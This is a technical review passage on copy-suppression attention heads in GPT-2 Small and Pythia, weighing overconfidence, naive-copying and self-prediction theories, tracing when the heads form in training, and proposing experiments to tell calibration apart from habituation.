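McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why anti-copying heads form, all of which they describe as speculative.

One theory is that anti-copying heads form to keep the model from becoming nearly certain of a token, since more confidence would lower the loss only slightly if the token is right but could raise it a lot if the token is wrong. The entropy and overconfidence results fit this theory, but they also fit the other two. The researchers suggest looking at the text where the head lowers the loss most, particularly at checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) when the head is just forming. If the theory is right, the model should have been nearly certain of the wrong token in that text.

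The examples from the trained model don't settle whether anti-copying heads correct overconfidence, because a case could count as copy suppression even if the copied token was only the tenth most likely prediction just before the head, with a probability of perhaps one or two percent.

Most words are more likely to occur in a text once they have already occurred in it. Early heads might learn to copy such words without checking whether they fit, for example by predicting "love" after "All's fair in love and". Anti-copying heads might form to counteract this. The proposed test is to see whether they form at the same time as copying emerges in other heads.

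**Cancelling self-prediction.** Because GPT-2 embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix, a token whose embedding $e_t$ went straight to the unembedding would, ignoring normalization, add

$$u_t \cdot e_t = \|e_t\|^2$$

to its own logit as the next token. The model would then tend to predict "love" immediately after "love". Anti-copying heads might form to cancel this tendency.

This theory can't explain the anti-copying heads in Pythia, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. But the strongest examples the researchers found were in GPT-2 Small and in copies of GPT-2 trained at Stanford, each of which uses one matrix for both. Sharing a matrix might therefore make the heads stronger even if it isn't necessary. To test the theory, the researchers suggest checking whether each position attends mainly to itself early in training.

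L10H7's failure to suppress function words such as "of" and "the" fits all three theories. Function words tend to have short unembedding vectors in GPT-2 Small, which may make the model less confident in them and also weakens their self-prediction. Seeing "of" once hardly changes how likely it is to occur again, so there is little reason to copy it naively.

The overconfidence and naive-copying theories are hard to separate because a wrong copy is often also an overconfident prediction. They differ mainly in how confident the model has to be. Naive copying can do harm even when the copied token has a low probability, if that probability is higher than it should be. The overconfidence theory, as the researchers state it, concerns predictions that are already close to certain.

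*All's Fair in Love and Love*, the team's blog post about the project, says they still aren't sure why models have heads dedicated to suppression. It suggests tracing these heads through the training of Pythia and the Stanford models.

### Copying comes before suppression

Tigges and colleagues took a first look at when these heads form in Pythia. At each checkpoint, they scored the heads that contributed to the name task and added up the scores for each type. Name mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. Copy suppression heads appeared on the same timescale, though how quickly they formed and how strong they became varied between models. This is only a rough test of the order, because the method for choosing heads is unreliable at early checkpoints, when the model still does the task poorly.

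Dahiya and Blondin studied the early period in which Pythia models assign the repeated name a higher probability than the right one. To find the heads responsible in Pythia 160M, they replaced the output of each of its 144 heads in turn. They kept the 21 heads whose replacement raised the right name's probability and its lead over both the repeated name and an unrelated one. They then tested these heads together on new names and sentence templates.

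To check that the heads were copying, the researchers changed only the information the heads read from the first mention of the repeated name, substituting another name. The original name's logit fell by 2.03 and the substitute's rose by 2.26. The heads therefore copy the specific name they read, rather than just favouring whichever name has occurred twice.

The researchers applied the same intervention to a group of 12 copying heads and another of 15 suppressing heads in a separately trained 160M model with more frequent checkpoints. The copying heads first had a reliably harmful effect at step 1,800, while the suppressing heads first had a reliably helpful effect at step 6,000.

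In the released Pythia 160M, the researchers followed L8H9, the head that suppresses the repeated name most strongly in the finished model:

| Training step | Average loss on text from The Pile | L8H9's attention to the second mention | L8H9's direct effect on the repeated name's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.73 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 2,000 | 3.14 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 2.96 | 0.85 | −1.34 |
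| 5,000 | 2.80 | 0.69 | −4.59 |

Multiplying L8H9's output by 16 at step 2,000 only raised the logit difference from −0.75 to −0.54, so the model still preferred the wrong name. Giving the head its fully trained weights reversed the preference, which suggests that it was not just a weak suppressor at that step. The same transplant closed 68% of the gap to the finished model in Pythia 410M and 41% in Pythia 1B. Transplanting the trained weights of eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11%.

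The finding that copying heads appear first is compatible with the earlier finding that both types of head appear on the same timescale. Pythia trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so 2 to 8 billion tokens correspond to roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000. In the released 160M model, L8H9 became active within that window, but after the copying heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which summarizes the analysis by Tigges and colleagues, also lists L8H9 as a copy suppression head. Both studies therefore probably observed the same development.

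Both the naive-copying theory and the overconfidence theory predict that copying develops before suppression, so finding this order doesn't favour either. The overconfidence theory predicts it because a model can't be overconfident in its copies before it has learned to copy. The reverse order would have counted against both theories.

The probabilities at step 2,000, just before L8H9 became active, are more informative. On average, Pythia 160M gave the repeated name a probability of 0.024 and the right name 0.012, and its top prediction was neither name in 98.7% of prompts. Doubling a token's probability lowers the loss by 0.69 if that token comes next, so a model at 0.024 can still gain a lot from more confidence. The model was therefore far from certain of the wrong name on these prompts, which favours naive copying over the narrow version of the overconfidence theory.

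This isn't decisive, because the model learned from ordinary text rather than from these prompts, and it may often have made confident but wrong copies on that text. Even a probability as low as 0.024 (2.4%) would be overconfident if the repeated name came next only 0.5% of the time.

The results for the self-prediction theory are also incomplete. Dahiya and Blondin traced two GPT-2 models from the Stanford set. Replacing the head that eventually became the suppressor lowered the logit difference between the two names by 1.93 and 1.51 at the end of training, but changed it by only about 0.002 at step 1,500. However, the prompts end with "to", so a head that stopped the model from predicting "to" again wouldn't have affected this difference. The heads might have been cancelling self-prediction at step 1,500 without this experiment detecting it.

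Dahiya and Blondin don't claim to explain why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may become useful only once the model copies, or the training data may determine the order. They suggest changing the data or intervening during training to alter how copying develops, then measuring the effect on suppression. If delaying copying also delayed suppression, that would be much stronger evidence of a causal link than the order alone.

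They also looked at what makes the mature L8H9 attend to the repeated name. When they replaced the output of the first MLP with its output for a prompt without a repeated name, the head's attention to the second mention fell from 0.93 to 0.68. The replacement removes information about repetition, but it may also change which name the later layers predict, so the result doesn't show whether the head responds to the repetition or to the predicted name.

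### A suppressing head that raises confidence

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found a suppressing head with the opposite effect on confidence. They trained a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and no MLP to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The model receives the unsorted list and then produces the sorted one, one number at a time. After "7", for instance, it has to copy the smallest number in the list that is larger than 7.

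When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were about 4.7 apart on average, the two heads split the range of numbers and each copied its own share. When the average gap was about 2.2, one head copied every number and the other lowered the logits of the numbers it attended to.

The researchers mean-ablated the suppressing head in the second model. Accuracy stayed the same, but loss and entropy rose slightly. The head therefore makes the model a little more confident, whereas L10H7 makes GPT-2 Small less confident.

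A suppressing head can make the model more confident if it lowers the logits of the alternatives more than the logit of the right answer. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 8 and its closest rival has a logit of 2. If the head subtracts 0.6 from the first and 1.4 from the second, the difference grows from 6 to 6.8, so the model becomes more confident even though both logits have fallen.

Urdshals and Urdshals's experiment gives only limited support to their conclusion that copy suppression calibrates a model in whichever direction it needs, lowering confidence when accuracy is low and raising it when accuracy is high. The model sorts with 100% accuracy, so any probability below 1 for the right number is underconfident. Any component that lowers the loss in such a model must make the model more confident in the right answers, whether or not the component responds to calibration. The researchers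 measured loss and entropy but didn't compare the model's probabilities with its accuracy at different levels of confidence.

The two heads also work in parallel in the same layer, so the suppressing head can't take the copying head's prediction as input. L10H7, however, comes after the heads whose predictions it suppresses. The list-sorting head has a similar effect on the logits to L10H7, but the same mechanism can't control when it suppresses predictions.

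The experiment is more useful as evidence of how a suppressing head can form. During training on the lists with small gaps, the second head copied a shrinking share of the numbers, and then its output turned negative across the whole range. Urdshals and Urdshals think these lists were too uniform to make a second copying head worthwhile. Weight decay shrank the head's weights until the head could no longer dominate any part of the range, but it could still lower the loss by slightly adjusting the other head's output. On lists whose gaps varied even less, the second head almost switched off. Heads may therefore learn suppression as a use for spare capacity, which isn't one of the three theories proposed for GPT-2. This explanation may not apply to language models, whose heads have far more to do than those of a list-sorting model.

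### Reliability curves for copied tokens

A better test would examine calibration only for the tokens that the model is about to copy. At each position in a sample of ordinary text, a researcher would pick the context token that the logit lens ranks highest just before L10H7, then record the probability that the model gives this token with and without the head, and whether the token comes next. Choosing the token before the head acts ensures that both versions of the model are compared on the same cases.

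Plotting how often the tokens come next against their stated probabilities gives two reliability curves, one with the head and one without. For any group $B$ of positions, the gap is

$$g(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B}(q_t - y_t)$$

where $q_t$ is the probability of the copied token and $y_t$ is 1 if it comes next and 0 if it doesn't. A positive gap means that the model is overconfident in its copies. Comparing the gaps for the same groups of positions with and without the head shows where the head improves calibration and where it makes it worse.

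In this invented example, one head corrects overconfidence and another subtracts the same 0.81 from every copied token's logit:

| Probability without the head | How often the token comes next | Probability with the correcting head | Probability with the uniform head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 48% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Both heads raise the loss whenever the copied token is right, and both reduce overconfidence in the second row. But in the first row, where the model is nearly calibrated, the correcting head hardly changes the prediction, while the uniform head makes the model badly underconfident.

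The groups should also separate contexts in which copying is usually right from those in which it is often wrong, since a single curve could average over the two. Tokens with the same predicted probability that don't occur in the context would provide a control. If the model without L10H7 is just as overconfident about those tokens, the problem isn't specific to copying. L11H10 suppresses a token more strongly when L10H7 is missing, so the test should include a version of the model without either head.

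None of the studies of anti-copying heads described here reports this test. McDougall and colleagues calculated their overconfidence score for the model's predictions in general, and Dahiya and Blondin compared the logits of two names.

Even a clear result in a trained model would not show why the head formed, because the other components have adapted to its presence. Researchers could investigate this with Pythia's public checkpoints, which were saved throughout training. In the 160M model, L8H9 became active between steps 2,000 and 3,000, so they could draw the curves for copied tokens at both steps and again later. If overconfidence led to the head, the model should be overconfident in its copies at step 2,000, and that overconfidence should shrink as the head grows stronger. Removing the head at the later checkpoints would show how much of the change depends on it.

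## How to tell calibration from habituation

When a bell rings near a cat, the cat may turn its head towards the sound. If the bell keeps ringing, the cat turns its head less and less. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* uses this example to explain habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. If a mouse then runs past, the cat may turn towards the bell again, which psychologists call dishabituation. The response can return, so the cat wasn't just tired. The bell also keeps producing the same electrical activity in the early auditory system, so the cat still hears it.

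### What would count as habituation in a language model

Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* summarizes the nine characteristics that Thompson and Spencer listed in 1966. The response to a repeated stimulus usually falls steeply at first and then levels off. It tends to recover if the stimulus is withheld for a while, and another stimulus, usually a strong one, can restore it. The weakening spreads to other stimuli, but a sufficiently different one still produces a full response. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin et al., 2009) substantially changed only a few of these characteristics and added one about long-term habituation.

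A language model could show only some features of habituation. Its weights don't change while it processes a text, so one text can't affect how it responds to the next, and long-term habituation is impossible. Within a text, the stimulus would be a word, and the pause between stimuli would be a stretch of other words. The response that weakens would be the model's tendency to predict the word again. An anti-copying head would cause this weakening, so its effect should grow with repetition.

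None of the studies of anti-copying heads described here calls them habituation, so this is a hypothesis without a known proponent.

### Predictions that differ

*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* uses the standard characteristics of habituation to predict how an animal's work for a reward changes within and between sessions. We can make similar predictions about anti-copying heads. Let $n$ be the number of times a token has occurred, $p$ the probability the model gives it just before the head acts, and $c$ how often it actually comes next in similar contexts. If the head produces habituation, it should subtract more from the token's logit as $n$ grows, even when $p$ stays the same.

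A head that corrected overconfidence perfectly would subtract

$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.7$, this is 1.35 whether the token has occurred once or eight times. If $c$ is also 0.9, the head should do nothing.

The head could also respond to $p$ and ignore $c$, in which case it would suppress confident copies whether or not the confidence was justified. Copy suppression, as McDougall and colleagues define it, requires only that a token be predicted and present in the context. Evidence that a head responds to predictions therefore counts against pure habituation, but it doesn't establish calibration.

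Calibration also predicts how suppression should change with the number of occurrences, because $c$ often changes with $n$. A phrase that has recurred eight times may be more likely to recur again than one that has occurred once. If $c$ rises while $p$ stays fixed, less of the confidence is unwarranted, so the ideal subtraction shrinks. In such contexts, habituation predicts more suppression with each occurrence and calibration predicts less.

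### What triggers L10H7

The number of exposures can't by itself explain what L10H7 does. In "All's fair in love and", the words "fair" and "love" have both occurred once, but the head attends to "love", which the model is about to predict. On web text, the 5% of source tokens the model was most likely to predict accounted for nearly all of the head's effect, although every other token had also occurred at least once.

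McDougall and colleagues also varied the strength of a prediction without changing the text. They used the name task, in which "Mary" occurs once before the model has to predict her name. They copied the residual stream at the end of the sentence and added different multiples of the output of L9H9, a name mover head, to the copy. They used this copy only to compute where L10H7 and L11H10 attend. The more of the output they added, the more both heads attended to "Mary". This also happened when they added only the part along Mary's unembedding vector, which does nothing except predict her name.

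Removing the prediction had the opposite effect. Without the name movers' signal, both heads attended to "Mary" and the first "John" almost equally. The sentence still contained "John" twice and "Mary" once, so a head that responded to the number of occurrences should now have favoured "John". However, the comparison left out the second "John", which the heads might have attended to more.

L11H10 also tends not to suppress a token that L10H7 has already suppressed. The number of occurrences is the same for both heads, so a response to repetition alone wouldn't explain this either.

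These results show that the heads respond to confidence, but not that they respond specifically to unwarranted confidence. L10H7 lowers the logit for "Mary" even though GPT-2 Small almost always correctly ranks "Mary" above "John". This doesn't rule out calibration, because a model can choose correctly between two names and still give the right one too much probability relative to words like "the" or "his". Campregher and colleagues found that strengthened heads also suppress true statements, but that doesn't settle the question either.

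Repetition could still contribute to the unexplained part of L10H7's query. Some entropy neurons respond to a general signal that a repeat is under way, and Stolfo and colleagues found that most become more active as the repeat continues. Their activity could reflect the amount of repetition or the model's confidence, which rises at the same time. Neuron 11.2870 fires mainly at the start of a repeat, which looks more like habituation but also fits calibration.

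The Pythia head L8H9 is harder to classify because it attends to the second mention of the repeated name. In layers 3 to 5 of the fully trained 160M model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the whole residual stream at that mention with activations from a sentence in which a third person did the giving. The logit difference fell from 3.79 to −0.33, but random vectors of the same length had almost the same effect.

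The finished model therefore relies on information at the second mention, but the replacement destroys all of it, including which name it is and the fact that it is a repeat. The name task is also confounded because people rarely give drinks to themselves, so "John" would be an unlikely recipient even if repetition itself had no effect.

### Training a model that gains nothing from copying

Changing what training rewards gives a different kind of evidence. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, they excluded from the loss the 31.7% of tokens that the model could have predicted by continuing an earlier matching pair of tokens. Copying these tokens correctly therefore did not lower that model's loss, but wrong copies elsewhere still raised it.

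At step 5,000, this model correctly continued repeated random sequences 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal model. A control that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so the smaller amount of training signal doesn't explain the difference.

At the end of training, the researchers examined the ten heads in each model that attended most strongly to the token that had followed the current one last time. In the altered model, six of the ten suppressed that token, compared with two in the normal model. Both models had processed the same repetitions, so exposure can't explain the difference. Suppression was more common in the model whose training rewarded copying less, as calibration would predict.

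But ten heads per model is a small sample, and the experiment is about what heads learn to do during training. A head could learn to suppress copying because wrong copies raise the loss, and still use repetition as its cue for when to suppress.

### Thirty copies of one word

Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, varied the number of exposures directly, using prompts with 1 to 30 consecutive copies of a noun. Wang measured the probability of the same noun both immediately after the copies and at the end of a new sentence such as "The word I keep thinking about is".

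Immediately after the copies, the probability rose with their number and levelled off at about 20 copies in the three models tested. In the new sentence, the average probability rose and then fell for 12 of 13 models. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after thirty. Wang calls many of the curves "satiation-like", after the way a word can seem to lose its meaning when a person keeps repeating it, but doesn't claim that models become fatigued.

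Wang's main statistic makes the effect look more universal than it is. For each word, it measures how far the probability after thirty copies falls below the highest probability at any number of copies, including thirty. This drop can never be negative, so even random variation would produce a positive average. The 12 average curves that turned downwards are better evidence.

Wang found that the probability stayed high in the original setting but fell in the new sentence. The number of exposures was the same in both, so it doesn't explain the fall, even though the fall looks like habituation. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021) explain in *Context-Specific Habituation* that habituation can depend on context. That doesn't account well for Wang's result, because an animal that has become used to a stimulus in one setting should respond more strongly in a new one.

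Calibration fits the contrast better. After thirty copies of a word in a row, a thirty-first is very likely, so high confidence is justified. The word is less clearly the right prediction at the end of a new sentence. But Wang didn't measure how often such words actually come next, so the experiment doesn't test calibration.

It doesn't fully separate repetition from length either. Wang replaced the thirty copies with random words, related words or thirty copies of "table", and the target's probability was much lower in every case. This shows that the target has to be in the prompt. Testing whether extra copies cause the later fall in probability would require a prompt with, say, three copies of the target and 27 other words.

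In three of the four models that Wang examined internally, the total attention to the copies also grew with their number. An anti-copying head that attended more to a word would suppress it more. But attention weights come from a softmax, which makes such growth likely even without any response to repetition. If each copy has weight $w$ before the weights are made to sum to one, and everything else has a total weight of $R$, the share of attention that goes to $n$ copies is

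$$A_n = \frac{nw}{nw + R}$$

The share after three copies is enough to calculate what to expect after thirty if $w$ and $R$ stay the same.

| Model | Share with 3 copies | Measured with 30 | Expected with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The comparison is rough because the measured shares are averages, but none is clearly above the expected value. So there is no sign that each copy attracts more attention because the word has recurred.

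Attention to thirty copies of a token in a row may also have little to do with copying or suppression. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in intermediate layers, a long run of one token attracts about as much attention as the first token of a text, which is the usual attention sink. The same small set of neurons contributes to both effects.

### Why loops don't weaken themselves

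Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same phrase. If repetition strongly increased suppression, each repetition would make the next less likely, and the loop would soon end. Persistent loops are therefore evidence against habituation that strong.

*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared loops that arise from natural prompts with repetition set up by examples in the prompt. The researchers converted each attention head's output into scores for the vocabulary and checked whether it favoured continuing the cycle. When the repetition came from examples, some heads favoured breaking the cycle. In natural loops, where habituation would have been most useful, most heads favoured continuing to some degree, and none significantly favoured breaking the cycle.

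Other work attributes loops to too much copying. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) summarizes a 2025 study by a different Wang and colleagues, which links the "repetition curse" to over-dominant induction heads and proposes restraining those heads to restore variety to the output. Sabry and Belz's own models had "anti-induction" scores near zero even after training on reversed sequences, but they use that term for copying a sequence backwards, so their result isn't evidence about suppression.

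*Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that neurons associated with repetition in Gemma-2B were most common in two of the same places in the network as induction heads. This suggests that the neurons and heads work together to keep a repetition loop going, although being in the same layers is only indirect evidence.

A model can get stuck in a repetition loop even if it has weak habituation, because support for the repeated token can grow by more logits than its suppression does. Suppose that over several passes through the loop, support rises from 3 to 9 logits and suppression rises from 0.5 to 2. Suppression has quadrupled, but net support has still grown from 2.5 to 7 logits.

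Loops are also compatible with calibration. Text that has repeated exactly many times usually keeps repeating, so a model that learned from such text should be confident. But calibration is hard to measure in a loop, because the model writes the text itself. If it gives the repeated token nearly all the probability, that token will nearly always come next, whatever a human author would have written.

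### Could habituation itself be a form of prediction?

Some theories of animal habituation involve prediction, so the contrast with calibration might look artificial. Prados et al. (2020) describe a theory by Wagner in which a recent stimulus stays primed in memory. When the stimulus returns, the priming keeps it from becoming fully active, so the response is weaker. *Habituation, Adaptation and Prediction Processes in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a 2023 review, also discusses habituation together with neural adaptation and prediction. Dissegna and colleagues describe habituation as dependent on context, which also suggests that animals learn where to expect a stimulus.

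But on this view, habituation in a language model would come mostly from heads other than anti-copying heads. An animal responds less to a stimulus it expects. The closest equivalent in a language model is the fall in loss when a token repeats, and induction heads cause much of that fall by predicting the token. An anti-copying head lowers the repeated token's probability, so it would reduce this kind of habituation.

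The two explanations are also compatible if a head uses repetition as its cue but training preserved the head because it improved calibration. For example, if wrong copies were most common for words that had occurred several times, a head could reduce overconfidence by suppressing those words more strongly, without directly estimating how reliable the prediction was.

### Crossing the number of occurrences with the prediction

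An experiment that varied the number of occurrences and the predicted probability independently would distinguish calibration from habituation, but nobody seems to have done this. McDougall and colleagues varied how strongly the model predicted a name that occurred once and recorded the heads' attention. Wang varied the number of copies but let the prediction change with it.

The experimenter has to hold the prediction constant, because repetition also affects the induction heads, which copy earlier text. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) presented GPT-2 Small with the same passage three times. During the third presentation, some of its induction heads attended to the matching places in both earlier ones.

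Researchers could use passages of equal length in which a noun occurs 1, 2, 4 or 8 times, with other nouns in the remaining places. They should space the occurrences apart to avoid creating an attention sink, and keep the last one at the same distance from the end. They would then edit the residual stream just before L10H7 so that the logit lens gives the noun the same probability in every passage, and use the edited version only for the head's query. Changing only the component along the noun's unembedding vector would leave any separate repetition signal intact.

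The table shows how much a head might subtract from the noun's logit in an invented example with the probability fixed at 0.90.

| Explanation | 1 occurrence | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the prediction, with attention spread over more copies | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| The same, plus a repetition signal | 1.00 | 2.14 | 3.46 | 4.35 |
| Ideal correction, if copying becomes more reliable | 2.20 | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

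The first row assumes that one copy gets 20% of the head's attention and that full attention would subtract 5. The second row also assumes that each copy's weight grows by half whenever the number of copies doubles. The third row assumes that the noun actually comes next 50%, 60%, 75% and 88% of the time.

Suppression grows in the first row only because the softmax has more copies to attend to. L10H7 could therefore meet the basic behavioural criterion for habituation without detecting repetition. To test whether it also uses a repetition signal, researchers could give the head the same query in every passage. If suppression then grew more slowly with the number of copies, some part of the original queries must have depended on repetition. This result could also help explain the unknown part of the query.

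Testing calibration also requires comparing contexts where copying is usually right with contexts where it is usually wrong, at the same predicted probability. The researchers would have to estimate from ordinary text how often copying is right for each number of times the noun has occurred. A head that responds only to the prediction would suppress the noun equally in both contexts, while a head that corrects overconfidence would suppress it more where copying is usually wrong.

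Growth with repetition is only one of the criteria for habituation, so the experiment should also test recovery and dishabituation. Recovery is difficult to test because any text added after the last copy competes for the head's attention, which may weaken suppression even without recovery. Dishabituation allows a fairer comparison because the researchers could interrupt a story with either an ordinary sentence or a line of code of the same length, then restore the same prediction. If the head produces habituation in the full sense, it should suppress the noun less after the code than after the sentence.
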